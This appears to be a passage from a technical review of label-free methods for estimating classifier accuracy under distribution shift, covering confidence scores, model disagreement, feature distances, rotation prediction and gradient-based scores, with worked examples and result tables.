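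Z(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) / T),

where fⱼ(x) is the logit for class j and T is a constant, normally 1. The first set of logits has an energy of −2.4 and the second −12.4. Peng and colleagues observed that the average energy of a dataset rises as its images get more corrupted and accuracy falls. Their score, Meta-Distribution Energy or MDE, applies a softmax to the energies of all N inputs and averages the negative logarithms:

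MDE = −(1/N) Σₙ log [ exp(Z(xₙ)) / Σᵢ exp(Z(xᵢ)) ].

A line fitted on labelled, corrupted datasets turns this into an accuracy estimate.

The score's average rank correlations with accuracy were about 0.99 on corrupted images and 0.85 on a text task. Its average error in estimating accuracy was 1.8 points on new collections of images for the same classes as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 3.4 points for the nuclear norm. On the text task, the score's error was 5.8 points and the nuclear norm's was 8.4. Both scores did badly when the most common class had at least five times as many examples as the rarest.

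The formula is a strange match for the observation behind it. It is equal to

MDE = log N + log(average of exp(Z)) − average of Z.

Adding the same amount to every energy leaves the MDE score unchanged, so MDE measures how much the energies vary but not their average level. A dataset in which every image has an energy of −2 gets the same score as one of the same size in which every energy is −12. The log N term also makes the score depend on the size of the dataset, so a line fitted on sets of 10,000 images can't be applied directly to a set of 2,000. The supporting theorem assumes a T close to 0, but the best experimental results came at T = 1. The evidence for MDE is therefore mainly experimental, and other researchers found that it did badly under some kinds of shift.

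### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, start from the geometry of the last layer. The absolute value of a class's logit is proportional to the distance between the input's features and that class's decision boundary. If the boundaries run through regions with few inputs, a large distance is a sign of a correct prediction. But the logits contain errors, and the exponential in the softmax magnifies them. When the network seems unsure of its predictions, MaNo therefore replaces the exponential with the first terms of its series:

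v(q) = 1 + q + q²/2 if Φ ≤ 5, and v(q) = exp(q) if Φ > 5.

Φ is the average of −log(softmax probability) over all inputs and classes, and it is low when the probabilities are spread out. Dividing each v by the sum over the classes gives normalised values σ. For logits of 8, 4 and 0, the exponential version gives the first class 0.98 and the polynomial version gives it 0.75. The final score is a matrix norm that emphasises large values:

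MaNo = [ (1/(N K)) Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ⁴ ]^(1/4),

for N inputs and K classes.

Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as a form of average entropy rises, so it measures confidence but not dispersity. Two details of the normalisation are odd. The polynomial also grows for very negative logits, so a logit of −8 gets more weight than a logit of 4. And Φ as printed is always at least log K, so the polynomial never applies with more than 148 classes. In their 2025 comparison, Deng and colleagues describe the criterion as a divergence from uniform predictions, which has a minimum of zero for any number of classes.

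On corrupted images MaNo and the nuclear norm were nearly level, with R² mostly above 0.96. They differed much more when networks had to recognise objects in a style absent from their training data, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. These are the average R² values for three networks:

| Dataset | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | MDE | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
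| PACS | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Peng and colleagues report much better results for MDE, with average R² values of at least 0.96 on images. But they measured R² on artificially corrupted images, where Xie and colleagues also found high averages for MDE, between 0.90 and 0.99. MDE seems to predict accuracy much better on corrupted images than on images in a new artistic style.

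Much of MaNo's advantage on PACS comes from its normalisation rather than its norm. For one network, replacing the ordinary softmax with the new normalisation raised MaNo's R² from 0.54 to 0.83 and the nuclear norm's from 0.61 to 0.85, slightly above MaNo's. On Office-Home, however, MaNo stayed ahead of the nuclear norm with the same normalisation, with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.83.

*ALSA* (2025) uses the logits without applying softmax, arguing that softmax loses information. It places anchors among the logits and estimates accuracy from how the logits are distributed. It reports that these estimates remain reliable when class frequencies differ between datasets.

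### Ranking models that answer questions about images

*Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses confidence to rank multimodal models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The abstract mentions 47 models and nine question-answering benchmarks, although the text also mentions 45 models and, for the main experiment, 32. Most are openly available models from 2023 and 2024, such as versions of LLaVA.

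Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is a classification over the model's whole vocabulary, so each token has a softmax probability. Tu and colleagues use these probabilities to compute uncertainty scores for the answer. One score is the negative logarithm of the lowest token probability, and another is the average negative logarithm across all the tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the scores are 0.69 and 0.34. Averaging a score over all the questions gives one number per model, and a lower number should mean a better model.

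The table shows the rank correlations with labelled performance. The last column gives the correlation from ranking the models by their labelled performance on another benchmark instead, averaged over the available benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Least likely token | Average over tokens | Performance on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| DocVQA | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
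| AI2D | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| TextVQA | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| ScienceQA | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| GQA | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| OCRVQA | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| MMMU | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Uncertainty predicted accuracy best on charts and scanned documents. It did worst on MMMU, which asks college-level questions in many subjects, and on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of real scenes. On both, performance on another benchmark was a slightly better predictor. Entropy worked better on MMMU, with a correlation of 0.66, but worse on average. The uncertainty figures are absolute values, so a correlation in the wrong direction would look just as good. This is more of a concern for the weak results than for a value of 0.9.

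Ranking closely related models was harder on some tasks. Among 15 variants of LLaVA, the least-likely-token score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.97 on TextVQA and 0.99 on ChartQA, but only 0.29 on AI2D. The variants' accuracies differed by 4 points on AI2D and by more than 20 on TextVQA. Comparing several randomly sampled answers from the same model gave a higher correlation on AI2D, 0.63.

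Nothing forces different models to have logits on the same scale, so these results are better than one might expect. The models in this collection were evidently similar enough in scale for the comparison to work fairly well. But the comparison can still mislead. A model that answers "B. Columbia" instead of "B" adds tokens that are easy to predict once the letter is there, which lowers its average uncertainty without making the answer any better. Tu and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to rank higher than it deserves. If the model always picks the most probable token, they could do this without training by dividing its logits by 0.5, which makes it more confident but leaves every answer the same.

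## What does disagreement between models show?

Disagreement between models depends only on their answers, so the scale of their logits doesn't affect it. Using disagreement to evaluate the models requires an assumption about how their errors are related, because two models can agree on an input by both being right or by making the same mistake.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

Suppose three classifiers answer yes or no to the same inputs, with unknown accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each one's errors are independent of the others' and equally likely in both classes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so classifiers 1 and 2 agree at the rate

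a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Each factor on the right measures how far a classifier's accuracy is above chance, from 0 at 50 per cent accuracy to 1 at 100 per cent. One pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns, but three classifiers form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the inputs, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of classifier 1's factor, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. That factor is therefore 0.8, and the classifier's accuracy is 90 per cent. Classifiers 2 and 3 have factors of 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80 and 70 per cent.

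The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Three classifiers that are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as three that are usually right, so the method requires assuming that each one does better than chance.

Now suppose that all three also fail together on a tenth of the inputs, such as X-rays from an unfamiliar machine, and behave as before on the rest. They agree on every one of those X-rays, so the agreement rates rise to 76.6, 69.4 and 65.8 per cent. The rates would be exactly the same if that tenth consisted of very easy X-rays that all three got right:

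| Classifier | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy, tenth all wrong | True accuracy, tenth all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 81% | 91% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 72% | 82% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 63% | 73% |

The estimates are within about a point of the truth if the classifiers find the same inputs easy, but 9 to 11 points too high if they fail on the same inputs. The estimates rank the classifiers correctly in both cases.

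A fourth classifier can reveal that the errors aren't independent. If the method's assumptions hold, the product for classifiers 1 and 2 times the product for 3 and 4 must equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. With a fourth classifier that is 60 per cent accurate outside the shared tenth, these come to 0.092 and 0.081. The mismatch shows that at least one assumption fails, but not whether the classifiers got the shared inputs right or wrong.

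The method can even rank classifiers in the wrong order if only some of them share errors. Suppose classifier 1 is 80 per cent accurate, while classifiers 2 and 3 are copies of a model that is 70 per cent accurate. Classifier 1 agrees with each copy on 62 per cent of the inputs, and the copies always agree with each other. The method then estimates that the copies are 100 per cent accurate and classifier 1 is 62 per cent accurate. Models that learn from similar data, as most language models do, may also share some of their errors.

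### Relaxing the assumptions

The idea is older than modern neural networks. Dawid and Skene applied it to human observers in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979), which *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) cites. Their method uses the current error rates to compute how probable each answer is for each case, uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats. For example, if three classifiers are 90, 80 and 70 per cent accurate and the classes are equally common, yes has a probability of 49 per cent when only the first classifier outputs yes. Each observer can have a different error rate in each class, but the method assumes that observers' errors are independent within a class.

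*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses the covariances between classifiers' answers, coded as +1 and −1. If errors are independent within each class, the covariance of two classifiers is the product of one number for each classifier and a common factor that depends on the class frequencies. Each classifier's number measures how far its average accuracy over the two classes is above chance. An eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives these numbers up to scale, which is enough to rank the classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses covariances between three classifiers at a time to estimate the accuracies themselves.

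Platanios and colleagues estimated classifiers' error rates from how often the classifiers agree, by solving an optimisation problem. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) adds logical constraints between classes. For example, if one classifier labels an animal a cat and another labels it a bird, at least one must be wrong.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to how the agreement-rate method handles independent classifiers. Accuracy on a finite test set is a ratio of two whole numbers. If the method's solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, it can't be exactly right, and the errors in that sample weren't independent. The shared-failure example would fail this test, but so would almost any real dataset, because even classifiers with independent errors show small chance correlations in a finite sample.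 The test therefore reveals little about how far off the estimate is.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) evaluates a single model by dividing its input into three parts that are independent once the label is known. For a model that diagnoses pneumonia, these could be an X-ray, a blood test and a recording of the cough. The target data needn't resemble the training data. But the parts would not be independent if severe cases were easy to recognise from all three and mild cases from none.

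### Two training runs of the same network

Two training runs of one network are about as far from independent as models get, yet their disagreement can still be informative. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared their answers on unlabelled test images. In principle, the disagreement rate could be anything from zero to twice the error rate. In practice it was close to the error rate itself. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, the averages over 100 networks were:

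| Difference between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the equality for networks trained on separate datasets. The setups in the last two rows are more useful in practice because they don't require a second labelled training set, but disagreement matches error slightly less closely. When two runs used the same images, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

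This equality between the disagreement rate and the error rate is incompatible with independent errors. Suppose two runs on a two-class problem each err on 10 per cent of the inputs and disagree on 10 per cent. They disagree only where exactly one of them errs, so they both err on the same 5 per cent of the inputs, five times the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The three-classifier formula would estimate the accuracy of three such runs at 94.7 per cent instead of 90. The same agreement rate therefore implies different accuracies depending on where the models came from.

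Jiang and colleagues prove the equality from calibration. The calibration in question is that of the whole ensemble of possible training runs, where the ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of runs that choose it. For two classes the proof is short:

1. Take all the inputs for which a share q of the runs answers "positive".
2. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an input with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
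3. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these inputs really is positive. A random run is wrong on those with probability 1 − q, and on the others with probability q.
4. The error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

With q = 0.8, both rates are 32 per cent. Averaging over all values of q shows that they are also equal across the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues call this the generalisation disagreement equality. They also show that the gap between the average disagreement and the average error can't exceed a particular measure of the ensemble's calibration error. This bound is loose. In the first row of the table, the calibration error was 4.4 points and the gap was 1.2.

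The proof concerns averages over many runs, so it doesn't explain why a single pair usually comes so close to equality. It also doesn't guarantee equality under distribution shift, where the ensemble may no longer be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

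### The calibration objection

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that this argument is circular. The calibration has to hold on the data where the accuracy is unknown, and checking that requires labels for those data. Anyone with those labels can compute the accuracy directly.

The average disagreement equals the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself. If 80 per cent of runs choose one class and 20 per cent the other, the predicted error is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, which is also the probability that two independently drawn runs disagree. Average disagreement is therefore another form of confidence, computed from votes instead of logits, and its calibration may also fail to carry over to target data.

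Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The calibration bound on the gap between error and disagreement is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where an evaluator most needs it. However, the gap itself levelled off and error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement seems to predict error better than the calibration theory can explain.

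In the final version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede the main point, which is that checking calibration with labelled test data would defeat the purpose. They add that calibration can apparently be taken for granted when the test data resemble the training data. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary test sets, but it gives up the theoretical guarantee for shifted data. Kirsch and Gal say that Jiang and colleagues added the caveat after seeing their preprint.

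### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses disagreement on shifted data without assuming that it equals the error. It builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that, on many datasets, plotting each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy gives points close to a straight line. To get this line, both accuracies must be transformed with the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.645.

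Drawing that line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, whenever the accuracies do. This gives a simple algorithm, ALine-S:

1. Compute the agreement rate of every pair of networks on the source data and on the target data.
2. Apply the probit to these rates and fit a straight line.
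3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the method doesn't apply.
4. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data, apply the probit, read off the target value from the line and convert it back into a percentage.

On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95 per cent source accuracy, the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which converts back to 88.3 per cent. The true accuracy line gives 87.4 per cent. The two lines differ more on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of images for the same classes, where the agreement line gives 87.6 per cent for the same network and the accuracy line gives 83.6 per cent.

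A second version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement of the particular networks under evaluation. Each pair gives one equation:

average of the two target accuracies = target agreement + slope × (average of the two source accuracies − source agreement),

where every accuracy and agreement rate is first transformed by the probit. With at least three networks, there are enough equations to solve for all the target accuracies.

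Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2, a new set of ImageNet photographs, and at least 150 for most of the other datasets. The table gives average estimation errors in points. The last column gives the errors from using plain agreement between networks as the accuracy estimate.

| Target data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
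| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue from other hospitals | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The claim that errors are at most 2 points where the linear relationship holds is slightly too strong, given the result on CIFAR-10.2. ALine is only a little better than ATC on the easier shifts, and worse on ImageNetV2. It does better than ATC on networks with low target accuracy.

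The last two datasets are the main exceptions, since neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely there. For cancer tissue, the line explains only 26 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 23 per cent of the variation in agreement. An evaluator could see the poor fit for agreement without any labels and decide not to trust the estimate, which is an advantage over ATC, which has no comparable check. But the link between the two lines is an observation from labelled benchmarks, not a theorem. If a new shift caused all the networks to make the same mistakes, agreement could stay high, and even lie on a perfect line, while accuracy fell.

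The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks. With random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of model, accuracies on foggy images fell on the usual line but agreement rates followed a different one. The networks can, however, be snapshots saved during a single training run. With such snapshots, ALine-D had an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

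### Models fine-tuned from one foundation model

Shared mistakes are a more obvious concern for foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then fine-tune briefly for a task. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same weights, and fine-tuning barely changes them. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of the training data, and different subsets of the data. Only random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on the target data as on the source data, so the agreement line missed much of the fall in accuracy.

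These are ALine-D's average errors, as a percentage of the true score instead of in points:

| Target data | Random last layer | Different order | Different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| SNLI, pairs of sentences | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

Copies of different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also fell on a common line after fine-tuning. With such a mixed collection, ALine-D's error on the Reddit questions was 3.6 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for ATC. These averages exclude datasets on which agreement didn't follow a line closely. The method was unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, as many now are. The experiments didn't cover long written answers.

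### Training models to find the errors

The methods so far take the models as they come. Chen and colleagues instead train extra "check" models whose purpose is to disagree with the classifier where it is wrong. Each round has three steps:

1. Train several check models on the labelled source data.
2. Flag every target input on which their majority vote differs from the classifier's answer.
3. Give each flagged input the majority answer as a provisional label, and include these inputs with a low weight when training the next round of check models.

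The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs that remain unflagged after five rounds. The method works if the check models are right where the classifier is right, keep disagreeing with it on flagged inputs, and are either right or divided on its remaining errors. Division helps because when the check models give several different answers, most of those answers differ from the classifier's. Provisional labels can help even when they are wrong, since they only have to stop the check models from giving the classifier's answer.

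Chen and colleagues used two kinds of ensemble to estimate accuracy on 59 combinations of training and test data. One uses networks with different random starting weights. The other also trains the networks to produce similar features for training and test inputs. For standard networks, the feature-matching ensemble's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points on digits and 2.2 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while average confidence was off by 40 and 35 points. On wildlife camera images, where some classes are much rarer than others and their frequencies change, the ensemble with only random starting weights did better, with an error of 1.5 points against 3.5. But its error on digits was 16.4 points, so choosing the right ensemble requires some knowledge of how the test data differ from the training data.

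On Amazon reviews, a poor list of errors still produced an accurate estimate of the model's accuracy. The estimate was off by only 1.8 points, although the list's F1 score was 0.43. F1 combines the share of flagged predictions that are wrong with the share of wrong predictions that are flagged, and is 1 when both are 100%.

Checking these conditions, like checking calibration, needs labels. For a shift from plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, Chen and colleagues report that the check models erred on at most 3.4 per cent of the images the classifier got right, but identifying those images required labels. If the check models learn the same shortcut as the classifier, they will repeat its errors with little disagreement, and the accuracy estimate will be too high.

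### Disagreement discrepancy

A cautious evaluator may prefer an upper bound on the error to a best guess. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for the worst plausible target labels by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on target data minus the rate at which they disagree on source data.

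If the critic's answers were the true labels, the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the real labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose the source error is 10 per cent, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 4 per cent of source inputs and 29 per cent of target inputs. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points. The target error is then at most 10 + 25 + 4.8 = 39.8 per cent. With only 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, the last term alone would be at least 18 points.

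The bound is useful only if the critic is restricted. A critic that could give any answer to any input would agree everywhere on the source data and disagree everywhere on the target data, and the bound would be 100 per cent. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics, which compute weighted sums of the classifier's features or logits. In tests on eleven groups of image datasets, the results for ordinary training methods were:

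| Method | Average error, in points | Cases where true error was within the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC, entropy version | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

An estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low would score about 50 per cent in the last column, so the confidence methods were clearly too optimistic. The bound on logits was almost never too optimistic, but its average error was more than twice ATC's. Dropping the sampling term gives up the formal guarantee but brings the average error close to ATC's.

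The bound computed from logits held in only 75 per cent of cases for networks trained to give source and target inputs similar features. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, because a linear critic can't easily agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs when their features are so similar. The discrepancy therefore stays small whatever the true error is.

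Their derivation also assumes the same labelling rule for source and target, a form of covariate shift. If only the labels change, as with Solozobov's fraudsters, any critic disagrees with the classifier about equally often on source and target data, so the bound stays close to the source error.

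## Can features, gradients and weights reveal how accurate a network is?

Confidence and disagreement depend only on a network's outputs. An image classifier first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts these into one logit per class. Two datasets can produce the same confidences from different features, so an evaluator who examines the features, gradients or weights may notice a shift that doesn't show in the outputs. The evaluator still needs an assumption, though, because Garg and colleagues' impossibility proof applies even to someone who knows the whole classifier.

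### Distance in feature space

Deng and Zheng estimate accuracy from how far the target features lie from the source features. They take the features from the layer before the last and summarise each dataset by its average feature vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary, separately and together. The Fréchet distance between source and target is then

distance = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_s Σ_t)^½),

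where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

To turn distances into accuracies, Deng and Zheng manufacture datasets for which they know both:

1. Take a labelled set of images that resemble the training data but played no part in training.
2. Replace the backgrounds with a patch from a randomly chosen photograph, and apply three of six changes, such as rotation or extra brightness. The labels stay valid.
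3. Measure the network's accuracy on the altered set and the set's distance from the training data.
4. Repeat this for many sets and fit a regression from distance to accuracy.

On these altered sets, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about -0.91, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of 12 kinds of object. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line and also a small neural network, which receives μ and a summary of Σ as well as the distance. These are their estimates for real datasets, in per cent:

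| Target data | Labelled accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS, scanned digits | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal, photographs | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech, photographs | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The straight line fails on Caltech because its photographs have plain backgrounds, which make them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training images. An easier dataset and a harder one can be equally far from the source data. For example, if a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the source data, targets with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 are equally far away. The neural network can partly correct for this because it also receives the average features. Even so, counting predictions with confidence above 0.7 had a typical error of 1.5 points on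 the three photograph collections, compared with 3.0 for the neural network. The same threshold was off by 18 points on the digits, and nobody could have known this without labels.

The method assumes that real shifts resemble the synthetic ones. If the target data contain new classes, the regression still returns an accuracy estimate, which Deng and Zheng concede will be wrong. The method also needs a lot of annotation on the source data, since swapping the backgrounds of the photographs required an outline of every object. All the altered sets reuse the same labelled images, so a thousand of them contain far less variety than a thousand independently collected datasets would.

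Even the random choices in step 2 affect the error. In *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*, Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) fitted the distance method on 1,000 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set from a public competition. When they refitted it on 1,000 new copies made by the same procedure, its typical error on the same validation data rose from 5.0 to 7.3 points. The error for average confidence, with a line fitted in the same way, barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1. No single method was best on every validation set. Averaging five methods reduced the error to 3.6 points for one network, and removing methods that disagreed with the rest reduced it to 2.9. But the team's competition entry, which also combined several methods, had an error of 6.9 points on the 100 hidden datasets, compared with 6.4 for the winner, so the combination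 probably suited the validation sets better than new data.

### Predicting how an image has been turned

An evaluator without class labels can still create labels for a different task. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) does this by rotating images. The network has shared feature layers and two final layers, one that predicts the class and one that predicts how far the image has been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both tasks shape the same features. The evaluator turns each unlabelled target image all four ways and measures how often the network recognises the rotation. A line fitted on altered, labelled datasets then converts this rotation accuracy into an estimated classification accuracy.

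The two accuracies had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 across 500 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for photographs of 12 kinds of object. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. On real data, the estimate was 3.7 points too high for CIFAR-10.1 and 12.4 points too low for USPS. The typical error on Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet photographs was 2.7 points.

Deng and colleagues suggest that classification and rotation accuracy move together because the tasks share features, so a shift that damages the features harms both. Joint training matters because the accuracy of a separate rotation network would show how difficult the images are for that network, and a classifier with different weaknesses could fail without any change in the rotation score. The method therefore can't evaluate an existing classifier unless it is retrained with the rotation task. On CIFAR-10,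 adding this task didn't reduce classification accuracy, whereas adding jigsaw puzzles made from the images reduced it by about two points.

Even with joint training, rotation accuracy correlates with classification accuracy across datasets for a single network, but not across networks. Deng and colleagues report both accuracies for five architectures on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. VGG-19 had the highest rotation accuracy and the lowest classification accuracy, and from their figures the rank correlation across the five is -0.6. This is weak evidence of a negative relation, because there are only five networks and their classification accuracies differ by little more than two points, but it gives no reason to rank networks by rotation accuracy.

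Some objects also have no clear upright position. A ball looks much the same whichever way up it is, so a target dataset with more balls would lower the rotation accuracy even if the classifier recognised every ball.

### Retraining on the network's own answers

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, measure how much a network's weights change when it learns from target data instead of source data:

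1. Label the target images with the classifier's own answers, called pseudo-labels.
2. Take the pretrained network from which the classifier started, and fine-tune a fresh copy on these images and pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same number of labelled source images.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of weights. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

A model with two weights shows why this might work. Suppose the true value is 3a + 4b, but b is 0 in all the training data. The smallest weights that fit these data are 3 for a and 0 for b. Retraining on one target input then finds the smallest weights that reproduce the model's own output for that input:

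| Target input (a, b) | Model's output | True value | Retrained weights | Distance from (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 7 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 11 | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.7 |

The output is always 3, so no method that uses only outputs could detect the growing error. The distance does grow, but it would grow by the same amount if b had no effect on the true value, in which case the model would always be right. The projection norm detects inputs that vary in unfamiliar directions, and the theorem connecting it to the error needs an assumption about the true weights to exclude the case where this variation doesn't affect the true value.

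On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the projection norm had an average R² of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for ATC and 0.92 for average confidence. The improvement was mainly on very hard datasets. The confidence methods often underestimated the error once it passed 40 per cent, while the projection norm worked up to about 90 per cent. Its mistakes were also almost uncorrelated with those of the other methods (between -0.19 and 0.05), whereas the mistakes of average confidence and ATC had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. Combining the projection norm with a confidence score should therefore help, although averaging it with ATC raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982.

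The projection norm needs enough target images for fine-tuning. With 100 images instead of 1,000, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.94 to 0.47. It also tends to overestimate error under label shift, because it responds to any difference between the datasets, including one that makes the task easier. Yu and colleagues also tested it on adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to make the network fail. When the true error was 100 per cent, the projection norm predicted 28 per cent, and the other methods predicted values below zero.

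### The size of the gradient

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, avoid the retraining by measuring only how strongly the target data would push the last layer's weights at the first step. They expect a stronger push when the network is less accurate. Their score, GdScore, takes one pass through the data:

1. Compute the softmax probabilities for each target image.
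2. If the highest probability is above 0.5, use the predicted class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, draw a class at random, with equal chances for all classes.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the pseudo-label).
4. Compute the gradient g of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights.
5. Combine its entries into the score (Σ |gᵢ|^0.3)^(1/0.3).

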